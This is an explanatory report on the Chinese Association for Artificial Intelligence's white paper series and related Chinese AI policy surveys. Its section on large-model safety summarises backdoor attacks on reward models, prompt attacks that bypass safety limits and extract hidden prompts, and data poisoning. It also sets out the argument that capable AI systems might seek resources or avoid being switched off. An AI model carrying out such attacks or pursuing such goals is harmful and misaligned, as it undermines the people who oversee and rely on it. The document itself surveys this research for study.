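# The white papers of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence

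## The association and its first white papers, to 2020

The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI, 中国人工智能学会) is China's national learned society for AI. It holds conferences, publishes journals, awards prizes and runs specialist committees in fields such as robotics and machine learning. It also issues white papers, which are survey reports on a single branch of AI or on the industries that use it. Many carry the series title 中国人工智能系列白皮书, or "China AI white paper series". The earliest seem to date from 2015, two years before the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI with goals up to 2030.

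### The association

CAAI was founded in Changsha in September 1981, with Qin Yuanxun as its first chairman. Chinese work on expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) was then at a difficult early stage, according to *The Development History of AI in China*, a textbook chapter on the Chinese e-book platform Zhangyue. At the founding conference, Yu Guangyuan chaired a large symposium on what AI was and told participants that an emerging science deserved active support. The following year, the association started China's first academic journal on AI.

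CAAI has its legal standing from the Ministry of Civil Affairs. It is the only national-level academic association for "intelligence science and technology" that the ministry has authorised, according to the Extenics Society of Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, one of its sub-associations. The Extenics Society is a fair example of how CAAI grew, having begun in 1987 as a society for "matter element analysis" within a different association. The society edits journals, popularises science and does consulting, and its office is now a research institute at Guangdong University of Technology. Other specialist bodies within CAAI cover intelligent robots, machine learning, pattern recognition, natural language processing and intelligent control, and a working committee deals with AI education.

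CAAI dealt with the government well before it had white papers. In 2009 it led a proposal to the national academic degrees committee and the Ministry of Education to make intelligence science and technology a "first-level discipline", a top-tier category in which Chinese universities can award master's and doctoral degrees. It also gives the Wu Wenjun AI Science and Technology Award, named after a mathematician who worked on proving geometric theorems by machine. In *关于2020年度吴文俊人工智能科学技术奖提名工作的通知* (2020), its call for that year's nominations, CAAI put the prize money at 2 million yuan a year and said the award carries the right to nominate for the state science and technology prizes. This gives CAAI a formal way to put people and projects forward for state honours, but it does not show whether the white papers ever had a similar route into policy.

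### Two kinds of white paper

The State Council's information office uses the Chinese term for "white paper" (白皮书) for documents that set out official policy on a subject. Think tanks, learned societies and companies use it for non-binding research reports, and CAAI's white papers are of this kind.

Most of the Chinese AI white papers that foreign analysts read are also research reports. *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers seven long reports by prominent think tanks, most of which have government ties. Those ties can blur the distinction between a research report and a government document. CSET's introductory note to *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, its translation of a January 2018 paper, describes the original as "government-issued", though it came from CESI,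 a think tank under the industry ministry. Readers may reasonably suspect that a white paper from a ministry's own institute hints at what the ministry will do next. They have less reason to read CAAI's surveys that way, because CAAI is not part of any ministry.

### The papers of July 2015

The first white papers came out around the China Artificial Intelligence Conference in Beijing in July 2015. The Zhangyue chapter gives this occasion and lists five papers under the joint title *China Artificial Intelligence White Paper*, one each on intelligent robots, natural language understanding, pattern recognition, intelligent driving and machine learning. It doesn't name a publisher, so the attribution to CAAI rests on the joint title, which is close to that of the later series, and on the match between the papers' subjects and the association's committees. The attribution is plausible, but a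 title page would be stronger evidence.

The conference had similar themes. CRI's radio report from Beijing, *2015年中国人工智能会议在北京召开* (2015), listed the main ones as the future of robots and the effect of AI on traditional industries. Zhao Yanwei, who worked for a maker of biometric devices, told the station that banks already used the company's face, iris and fingerprint readers widely in their back-office systems. Pattern recognition was therefore already a business as well as a research field when the white paper on it appeared.

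The table lists the five papers and the joint report that followed in 2017. Its third column gives the CAAI committee whose field matches each subject. That committee probably had the relevant expertise, but the table does not record who did the drafting.

| Date | Subject | Matching CAAI committee or partner | Place of the subject in the 2017 AI plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Intelligent robots | Intelligent robots (a branch since 1993) | Industrial and service robots, entering practical use |
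| July 2015 | Natural language understanding | Natural language processing | At the core of planned "cognitive computing" models |
| July 2015 | Pattern recognition | Pattern recognition | Voice and visual recognition, as existing strengths |
| July 2015 | Intelligent driving | No committee of that name in the textbook's list | Unmanned driving, entering practical use |
| July 2015 | Machine learning | Machine learning | Unsupervised learning, as a problem to solve |
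| November 2017 | Commercial uses of AI | Roland Berger, a management consultancy | The plan opens the report's summary |

### Who writes a society's white paper

The title pages of a white paper from a sister society, the Chinese Institute of Electronics, give an idea of how such papers are produced. Li, Tian and colleagues (2021) wrote *新一代人工智能白皮书（2020年）*, on "new-generation AI", for the institute, a forum on the digital economy, and the research arm of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. The people involved were organized in three layers.

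The steering committee at the top had six members. Four were academicians of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and the other two were officers of the Institute of Electronics. The expert committee below it had seven members, four from universities and three from companies: the chief technology officer of the search company Baidu, a co-founder of SenseTime and a manager at the state shipbuilding group. The drafting group had nine members. The institute and SenseTime each supplied one of its two heads and one of its two deputies.

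The academicians' names lend the paper authority, but none of them was in the drafting group. SenseTime had people in both the drafting group and the expert committee, so a company with products to sell helped to write and advise on a survey of its own industry. This doesn't prove that CAAI organised its own volumes in the same way, but it suggests that the drafting group listed on a title page is a better guide to where a text came from than the list of eminent advisers.

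CAAI's 2017 partnership was simpler, involving only CAAI and the consultancy Roland Berger. Most of the charts in their report credit both partners' analysis, but the appendix, a catalogue of AI uses by industry, bears only Roland Berger's name. *《中国人工智能创新应用白皮书》发布 详解AI第三次浪潮* (Wang, Li and Jiang, 2017), the article that introduced the report, also came from the consultancy. Roland Berger probably did a good share of the work.

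### The 2017 report on commercial uses

CAAI and Roland Berger's *中国人工智能创新应用白皮书* ("White Paper on Innovative Applications of AI in China", 2017) has the names of both organisations on its cover but not the series title. It is best treated as a companion to the series. The partners drew on their consulting and project work and on interviews with start-up managers, AI developers and executives in industries that use AI. They wrote for companies considering whether to invest.

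Their first part is a primer that divides the history of AI into three waves: logical reasoning and machine translation in the 1950s and 1960s, expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s, and, from 2006, systems that learn from data. More data, cheaper computing and better algorithms drove the third wave. To show how much data matters, the partners reproduce results for a model that identifies parts of the body in medical images. Its average accuracy was 8% with the smallest training set and almost 96% with one forty times larger.

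The report also separates narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which could carry its skills from one field to another. It describes general AI as having no visible technical path and not being a mainstream topic, and so covers only narrow systems. That leaves mostly the question of which business processes to automate first.

The partners cite a forecast that the world AI market would grow by 43% a year, from $126 billion in 2016 to about $3.1 trillion in 2025. Investment in AI companies rose from $588 million in 2012 to almost $5 billion in 2016. China ranked second to the United States in number of AI companies, patent applications and funding, and nearly 80% of its AI companies were in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

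For China they estimate that AI will bring about 10 trillion yuan of economic benefit by 2030. They then put a value on the four traditional industries where they expect the greatest effect:

| Industry | Estimated value by 2030 (billion yuan) | Main sources of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 600 | Risk control, asset allocation, automated investment advice |
| Automotive | 500 | Self-driving technology |
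| Retail | 420 | Product recommendations, better sales forecasts |
| Health care | 400 | Drug development, help with diagnosis and monitoring |

The sector estimates add up to 1.92 trillion yuan, less than a fifth of the headline figure. The partners do not break down the rest, and the two may not measure the same thing, since the headline figure appears to include knock-on effects across the economy. The sector estimates have no published calculation. They are better evidence of where a consultancy expected its clients to spend than of what AI would be worth.

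The readiness score is the part of the report with the clearest method. The partners rated 13 industries on 17 questions, scoring each from 1 to 5. Six questions concerned the organisation (such as its leaders' vision or its tolerance of failure), seven concerned data and workflow, and four concerned experience with AI. Finance, retail, health care and cars scored highest. Manufacturing and telecoms had plenty of good data but weaker organisations, while education was interested but still collecting data. The partners based the scores on their own projects and on expert interviews, so another team could well have ranked the industries differently.

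Examples of applications follow. A car marketing firm in the United States cleans and analyses more than a thousand data points to rank likely buyers, and its clients' sales revenue reportedly rose by 30%. An AI system from Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital recognised breast cancer cells in 92% of cases, and in 99.5% when combined with a pathologist's analysis. Self-driving cars were moving from level 2 to level 3 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (full automation). All the examples are successes, and there is no information on how often such projects fail.

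The recommendations are for company managers. The partners advise a firm to first find the uses of AI that fit its business and pay off quickly, then check what it lacks in leadership, culture, digital systems and staff, and then draw up a plan with dates. They also advise it to set up a dedicated team under a senior executive, make small investments in many AI start-ups, and train both managers and front-line workers. Their last and most important recommendation is to start collecting data now. This part contains no requests to the government for a law, a budget or a standard. Roland Berger sells this kind of advice, so it has an interest in concluding that firms should act at once.

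### The early subjects and the 2017 AI plan

The State Council completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. DigiChina, a group of specialists on Chinese technology policy, translated it into English in *Full Translation* (2017). The plan has three stages. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

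The plan covers all five subjects of the July 2015 white papers, as the table above shows. The white papers came out two years before the plan, so they cannot have been a response to it. The overlap is also weak evidence that they influenced it. The five subjects were the main branches of the field, and the state had funded several of them for decades. Intelligent robots had been in the national high-technology research programme since 1986. The State Council had also issued *Made in China 2025*, its strategy for manufacturing, two months before the conference. CAAI's specialists and the government's planners were looking at the same research and industries, which would be enough to produce similar lists.

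The Roland Berger report clearly follows the government's July plan. The partners open their summary with the plan and credit it with taking the Chinese AI industry to a new height. Their estimate of 10 trillion yuan by 2030 also matches the State Council's target for AI-related industries in that year. They don't explain how they derived it, so it may well be the government's goal presented as a forecast.

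The choice of industries differs more. The State Council named agriculture and national defence among the fields where China should use AI widely by 2025, along with manufacturing, medicine and cities. CAAI and Roland Berger scored 13 industries for commercial readiness, and neither agriculture nor defence was among them. That test favours banks and shops with clean data and paying customers, whereas the State Council also had to consider food supply and military strength.

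The government's plan and the partners' advice differ most on safety. The State Council warned that AI could disrupt employment, violate personal privacy and unsettle law and international relations, and it called for development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". It wanted the first ethical norms in some areas by 2020, and the first AI laws and a capacity to assess AI security by 2025. (The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security.) The partners' advice to companies four months later has no step for assessing harm. They present shop cameras that record customers' facial expressions and body language as opportunities, along with insurance prices based on people's behaviour online and offline, and don't discuss privacy. They treat job losses chiefly as a question of staff attitudes, with retraining as the remedy. This is partly because they were writing a guide to making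 money from AI, but they cite the State Council's plan, which describes these risks, on their first page of findings.

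## White papers of 2021 to 2023, large models and safety

Much Chinese writing on AI in 2023 started from ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, and discussed large models (大模型), the very large pre-trained systems behind such chatbots. The titles and contents of CAAI's white papers from 2021 to 2023 are unconfirmed, so it is unclear what they covered on large models, safety or ethics. Any work by CAAI's ethics committee is also unconfirmed. This lack of evidence doesn't mean that the association did not address these subjects.

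Surveys from outside the series show how Chinese specialists saw large models and their dangers at the time. The surveys differ most on the purpose of "alignment", the effort to make an AI system act on people's intentions and values.

### A survey in a research funder's journal

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), four researchers at the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, wrote *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向* ("Key Technologies and Future Directions of Large Models"). The paper appeared in the journal of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state funder of basic research, which also supported the work. It covers five topics: base models, alignment with human preferences, running and evaluating models, models that handle images or sound as well as text, and safety and control.

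The white papers trace the boom in large models to a "scaling law" that OpenAI published in 2020. Performance improves in steady steps as developers multiply a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), data and training time, while details of the design matter little. Most developers, in China and elsewhere, use a type of neural network called the Transformer, usually a version that writes text from left to right.

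Liu and colleagues see data as a weakness for China. WuDao, a Chinese collection, held 3 terabytes of text, but its makers had released only 200 gigabytes. Common Crawl, a foreign open archive of web pages, holds petabytes (thousands of terabytes). Foreign collections were also more varied, with program code and academic sources as well as web pages.

### Alignment as a training method

Liu and colleagues describe two purposes for alignment. The first is to get a model to apply the knowledge it gained in pre-training to what people ask of it. The second is to correct biased or discriminatory behaviour that the model learned from its data, and to make its output more predictable.

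They describe two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, which human experts usually write, and train the model to respond in the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people label or rank a model's answers. Developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which scores text on how well it fits human preferences. An algorithm then adjusts the large model so that its text earns higher scores.

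Both methods assume that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. On evaluation, Liu and colleagues concede that human judgements are subjective and unstable, and that automatic tests are often incomplete or leak into the training data. They still consider human experts, or an advanced model such as GPT-4, more reliable for judging open-ended tasks. They don't discuss what developers should do when a model's work becomes too hard for people to check, although that would undermine both methods.

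The survey also covers hallucination, the tendency of large models to produce content that contradicts the user's input, the earlier conversation or known facts. One remedy is to have the model look up information in an outside knowledge base and show its search path, so that users can see where an answer came from. This makes the model more reliable but has little to do with the goals it pursues.

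### What "safe and controllable" covers

The State Council's 2017 plan called for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable", and Liu and colleagues use similar words for their fifth topic. They mostly mean control over what a model writes. During training, developers can put special symbols at the start of each text to mark its attributes, or tune the model on human ratings of qualities such as usefulness and safety. Once the model is in use, they can constrain text generation, add a module that checks inputs and outputs, or put controlling information into the prompt.

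Liu and colleagues conclude that the central task for Chinese research is to make base models and the next generation of the technology *zizhu kekong*, roughly "independent and controllable". In Chinese technology policy, this phrase usually means not relying on foreign suppliers. Neither this national sense of control nor the earlier one concerns a system that escapes human control.

On safety itself they list six threats, nearly all of them attacks by people:

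| Threat | What an attacker does | What the survey reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Queries a commercial model and trains a local one on the answers | Researchers partly copied the abilities of OpenAI's models on particular tasks |
| Data theft | Extracts private training data from a model | Differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model reveals about any one record, offers some protection |
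| Adversarial attack | Alters the input to cause errors | Large models resist better than older ones but are still not robust enough |
| Backdoor attack | Plants a hidden trigger during training | A backdoor in the reward model can let trigger text steer the output |
| Prompt attack | Writes instructions that get around safety limits | A large model can generate such prompts itself, and can steal the hidden prompts of other applications |
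| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data | A large model can automate the poisoning of data used to tune other models |

The backdoor result matters most for alignment. The reward model is supposed to train the large model to follow human preferences, so an attacker who corrupts it can use the alignment process itself to attack the large model. Several of the other results involve using one large model to attack another, so attacks take less effort as models improve.

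Liu and colleagues make safety one of their three directions for future research. They call for methods to screen training data and detect backdoors, a set of safety measures with a platform for testing models against them, and research on the safety of generated content. Screening and backdoor detection directly address two of the six threats. Liu and colleagues propose no research specifically on model theft, data theft or prompt attacks, though a broad testing platform might cover these.

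The proposal on generated content is openly political. Liu and colleagues want to strengthen "online ideological" safety, both inside the model and through a system that reviews its output for ideologically improper content. Here *anquan* (safety or security) includes protecting official ideology. They also mention privacy, bias, false information and malicious use, and say models must comply with the law and have correct values. They cite no particular law or technical standard, and don't explain who would decide which values are correct.

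The survey by Liu and colleagues does not cover catastrophic harm, such as loss of human control or the use of AI to cause mass casualties. They submitted it three months after the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Some of their other proposals still bear on control. They want research into ways to trace a model's behaviour as it happens and intervene in its decisions, which would help anyone trying to oversee a powerful system. They also set a goal of building models that improve themselves through feedback from their surroundings, and give no warning about it.

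### The argument from goals

*大语言模型对齐* ("Large Language Model Alignment"; Xiong Deyi, 2023) surveys the concepts, methods and evaluation of alignment. Xiong argues that developing general intelligence requires combining intelligence (智) with goodness (善), and draws on two ideas from the philosophy of AI. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a highly capable system could in principle pursue almost any aim, including a harmful one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

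If both ideas are right, making a system more capable won't give it good values, and even a system with a harmless goal could come into conflict with people. This gives alignment a purpose that the Shenzhen survey leaves out. A developer who wants only a helpful and polite chatbot can stop when users are satisfied, but one persuaded by Xiong's premises also has to ask what the system would do if it became much more capable or had the chance to act against its developers' wishes.

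Both premises are open to dispute. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and it doesn't show that current training methods are likely to produce one with dangerous goals. Instrumental convergence applies most clearly to systems that pursue goals over long periods, which poorly describes a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Xiong's case becomes stronger as developers build systems that plan and act on their own. Xiong also observes, with less reliance on theory, that large language models were gaining abilities quickly while research on the harder problem of aligning their values lagged behind.

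Xiong's survey appeared at the Chinese National Conference on Computational Linguistics (CCL), which Harbin Institute of Technology hosted from 3 to 5 August 2023, according to CCL's *Proceedings of the Frontier Forum* (2023). Liu and colleagues, who work at the institute's Shenzhen campus, submitted their survey on 18 August. Arguments about the goals of advanced AI were therefore available at a mainstream Chinese conference close to them. Their survey more likely omits these arguments because it emphasizes other topics than because Chinese researchers were generally unaware of them.

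Other specialists focused on more immediate problems. At the same conference, Xi, Zheng and Gui (2023) gave a tutorial, *Safety and Ethical Concerns of Large Language Models*, on social bias, weak robustness and data poisoning, all of which can lead a model to produce harmful content. Deng and Ren (2024) reviewed 2023 in *2023年生成式AI大模型发展热点回眸* and listed alignment as a key technology, along with multimodal models and methods for adding knowledge. The safety challenges they identified were data privacy, biased values, copyright disputes and the spread of false news. Like the Shenzhen group, they treated alignment as a technique for building models and did not list it among the dangers.

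*A survey on the safety of large language model*, a later article in the journal *CAAI Transactions on Intelligent Systems*, covers the safety of both models and the content they generate. It classifies the risks, examines their causes, and reviews ways to evaluate and reduce them. It calls the problem urgent. Although the journal bears CAAI's name, the article gives its authors' views and is not part of the white paper series.

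## White papers since 2024 and the series' weight in policy

CAAI may well have continued the series in 2024, 2025 or 2026, but this is unconfirmed, as is any change in how the series treats safety. A likely subject for a new volume is embodied AI (具身智能), which perceives and acts through a physical body such as a robot. Chinese researchers took a strong interest in it during this period, and other publications show what concerned them.

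### Embodied AI outside the series

*A Comprehensive Survey on Embodied Intelligence* (Sun, Chen and Ji, 2024) appeared in one of the association's journals, *CAAI Artificial Intelligence Research*. It presents an approach called Bcent, which aims to make embodied systems more adaptable, robust and intelligent. A robot that copes with unexpected conditions is less likely to hurt someone, but robustness is only part of safety, because a robust robot can still carry out a harmful instruction.

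The China Computer Federation, a separate learned society, dealt with the dangers more directly. It invited more than 20 experts from universities and companies to discuss them and published their views in *具身智能安全：内涵及治理* (2025) ("Embodied AI Safety: Meaning and Governance"). An embodied system combines hardware, software, algorithms and data, and the federation warned that an attacker could exploit any of them to injure people or invade their privacy. Liu and colleagues also worried mostly about attackers in their 2023 survey of large models, but an attack on a robot can cause physical harm. The experts reached a preliminary consensus on what embodied AI safety means and how to protect and govern these systems, and issued a joint appeal.

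The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), worked with a Shanghai humanoid robot company and a testing laboratory on *具身智能训练场研究报告 (2026年)* (2026), a report on "training grounds", where robots practise real tasks and developers collect the data. Language models could learn from large amounts of existing text, but nobody had systematically recorded the physical work that robots need to learn from. CAICT considers this shortage the main constraint on the field. Training grounds were opening across China, but many offered similar tasks, produced limited data and had no lasting business model. MIIT is responsible for industrial planning questions like these.

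### What would count as influence

A white paper can affect policy in several ways, which leave different kinds of evidence. The clearest would be a citation in a government document or technical standard, especially one that credits the white paper with a definition or requirement. An author who sits on an official expert committee can pass ideas on, but might have given the same advice without writing a white paper. Officials who speak at a launch may be interested in the subject or may only be showing courtesy to the host. A later policy that matches a recommendation suggests influence if the recommendation was new.

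It is unclear whether any of this evidence exists for the CAAI series. The association's right to nominate people for state science prizes is separate from the white papers. Its 2017 report with Roland Berger advised company managers, so the question of whether policymakers adopted its recommendations hardly applies.

An example from Beijing shows how little a launch can prove. The opening ceremony of the Chinese Congress on Artificial Intelligence in late 2024 included the release of a white paper on the city's AI industry, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024). The city had more than 2,400 AI companies, and the white paper's compilers expected its core AI industry to pass 300 billion yuan that year, a rise of more than 12%. Beijing would therefore meet the goal of an existing three-year plan one year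 early. The white paper clearly had official attention, but its main finding measured progress towards a target that was already policy. (Its subject is one city's industry, so it probably lies outside the CAAI series, in which each volume covers a branch of AI.)

Recommendations that have been adopted raise a similar difficulty. In July 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a think tank under the e-commerce company JD, published a white paper on "trustworthy" AI. CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated it, highlights three of its policy recommendations: more legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in artificial general intelligence research.

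If China then passed a law on trustworthy AI, that alone would be little evidence of the white paper's influence, because the 2017 AI plan had already called for the first AI laws by 2025. A think tank that repeats the government's plans will look influential when the government carries them out. The proposals on insurance and general intelligence are more specific and would make better tests, provided that no earlier official document contained them. To show influence, a historian would need to find an idea that appears in both the white paper and later policy but not in earlier policy. Even then, the same experts might have suggested the idea to both sets of drafters.

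### CESI and the making of standards

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), also under MIIT, is much more directly involved in making rules. Technical standards set out shared definitions, requirements and tests, so a company that knows which ones are coming can prepare its products for them. One appendix to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* lists all of China's current and planned AI standards. Other appendices describe uses of AI in fields such as mass surveillance and smart logistics.

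CESI wrote this white paper in 2021 to help put into practice the government's 2020 guidelines for building a national system of AI standards. The white paper set out a framework for the system, listed the standards within it and recommended which work to do first. It also reviewed the main standards bodies in China and abroad, and introduced internationally recognised models of an AI system's life cycle. CESI itself was the "compiling unit", so the white paper's link to the ministry comes from the organisation that wrote it and doesn't depend on the other posts of individual authors.

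In the preface, CESI acknowledges large gaps in the industry's underlying technology, few commercially successful applications, and high barriers to using AI in the rest of the economy. It presents standards as part of the remedy, citing a 2019 decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee that called for stronger "standards guidance". Even here, influence is hard to separate from obedience, because CESI helped to shape the details of a programme whose direction the party and the government had already chosen.

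In 2024, MIIT, the party's cyberspace office and other bodies issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, which govern how China writes standards for AI technology and its uses in industry. A document like this is a good place to look for traces of earlier white papers. A borrowed definition or category would be better evidence of influence than a shared general topic, because any list of AI standards is likely to cover subjects such as data, chips and safety.

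CESI had also published a separate white paper on standards for AI *anquan* (safety and security) in November 2019, which lists the standards in force a month earlier. In it, safety means requirements that a developer can test a product against. This is more practical than a general call for responsible AI, but it favours problems that engineers already know how to measure.

### CAICT's regular surveys

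CAICT resembles CAAI more than CESI does, because it surveys the whole field and not only standards. Its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* reviews policy, technology, applications and governance, and identifies three directions for the next stage of AI: innovation in algorithms and computing power, the engineering needed to use AI on a large scale, and trustworthiness and safety. CAICT thought that responsible AI already had general support and that the next task was to apply abstract principles throughout a system's life, from design to use.

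CAICT has kept publishing, so readers can follow changes in its thinking. By January 2026, its report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告 (2025年)* (2026), described AI as turning from a tool into a partner, with agent products moving from perceiving and understanding towards deciding and acting on their own. CAICT also saw growing international competition over AI standards, and it covered safety governance as well as standards and testing. The shift to agents matters for safety because a system that acts can cause harm in more ways than one that only classifies images or answers questions.

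CAAI has no place within MIIT equivalent to that of CAICT or CESI. Its specialists may know as much about a branch of AI as their staff, but a ministry can ask its own institutes for a draft and knows what they are working on. CAAI's distance could also be an advantage, because a learned society has less reason to defend the ministry's programme. That would make an original recommendation in one of its white papers more interesting, though no more likely to reach an official.

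### A scientist who advised lawmakers directly

Scientists can also address lawmakers directly, without a white paper. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a professor of computer vision and pattern recognition, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises many of the legislature's powers between its annual sessions. DigiChina published an English translation of the lecture as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

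Much of the lecture would have suited a learned society's survey. Tan divided the history of AI into six periods and distinguished specialised AI from general AI. Specialised AI had made great progress on single tasks, while general AI was still at an early stage. Systems of the time were good at perception and learning but very weak at abstraction and reasoning. Tan blamed several of the field's past slumps on unrealistic goals and told the committee that support for innovation should include tolerance of failure.

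Tan also discussed the risks of AI, describing an "angel camp", which expected it to bring a fourth industrial revolution, and a "devil camp", which considered it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Tan cited a February 2018 report in which 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, warned that malicious uses of AI could threaten digital, physical and political security. Tan told the lawmakers that possible social problems included loss of control over security, damage to legal and ethical order, loss of privacy, and a speculative bubble. CAAI and Roland Berger had left privacy out of their advice to companies a year earlier.

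The lecture is strong evidence of access, because its audience is known and had the power to make law, but it is weaker evidence of influence. Tan opened with President Xi Jinping's statements on AI and the 2017 AI plan, so the lecture partly explained existing policy to the people who would help carry it out. It ended with suggestions for China, but showing that any of them changed a law would again require a comparison with earlier policy. Tan spoke as an officer of the academy, so the lecture is not evidence of CAAI's own standing with lawmakers.

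### The Georgetown translations

Foreign readers mostly know Chinese AI white papers through translations. In November 2023, CSET selected seven of its translations as the most noteworthy, and none were of CAAI documents.

| Subject | Publisher | Published in Chinese | CSET translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standards, 2018 edition | CESI | January 2018 | May 2020 |
| The AI industry in 2019 | Qianzhan, a private research firm | October 2019 | December 2019 |
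| Standards for AI security | CESI | November 2019 | May 2020 |
| Trustworthy AI | CAICT and JD Explore Academy | July 2021 | August 2021 |
| AI standards, 2021 edition | CESI | July 2021 | September 2021 |
| Software frameworks for building AI | CAICT | February 2022 | June 2023 |
| The state of AI in 2022 | CAICT | April 2022 | June 2022 |

CAICT and CESI account for six of the seven on the list, which gives some idea of whom foreign specialists consider important. The list reflects those specialists' attention rather than influence in China, where officials read the originals. An industry report by Qianzhan, a private market research firm, was available in English within about ten weeks, while CAICT's paper on software frameworks took more than 15 months. These delays don't indicate how useful either paper was to Chinese officials.

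The list is also a selection from one centre's work, so it doesn't rule out translations of CAAI volumes elsewhere.

### The white papers of June and October 2026

Government white papers have a different relationship to policy from the association's. On 17 June 2026, the State Council Information Office issued one on reforming global governance, which covered AI alongside topics such as climate change, outer space and the polar regions. *中国政府发布白皮书，推动人工智能全球治理* (Liu Yuanyuan, 2026), a report in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the launch, where foreign minister Wang Yi announced that China was speeding up preparations for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China supported the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and would explore international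 cooperation on regulating it.

This white paper already states the government's position, so it is more useful to ask whether the government acts on it and who advised the drafters than whether a ministry later adopted its ideas.

A second white paper, released in Beijing on 31 October, is a research report with some official participation. The compilers were the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China and a centre for AI cooperation with the countries of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Another 24 institutions took part, including the International Cooperation Center of the National Development and Reform Commission. The paper looks more official in Science and Technology Daily's *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance Released* (2026), which introduced the paper's people-centred approach as "China's principle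 on developing AI".

Its principles, which include openness, inclusiveness and "secure and controllable" AI, are close to the government's. Most of the examples that Science and Technology Daily reported are practical projects abroad. One, in Brazil, cut family farms' material and labour costs by 8 to 12% and raised corn and sugarcane yields by 6 to 10%. Another is a Chinese weather-warning system that more than 40 countries use through the cloud. The example for security and governance is a large model for international legal work that Renmin University released. The university thus helped to compile a survey that promotes its own product, much as SenseTime helped to write a survey of its own industry in 2021.

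The October paper has a documented link to the government through the planning agency's centre. If a CAAI volume listed a similar body on its title page, that would show that people close to policy had worked on the text or lent their name to it, but not that a ministry had used it.
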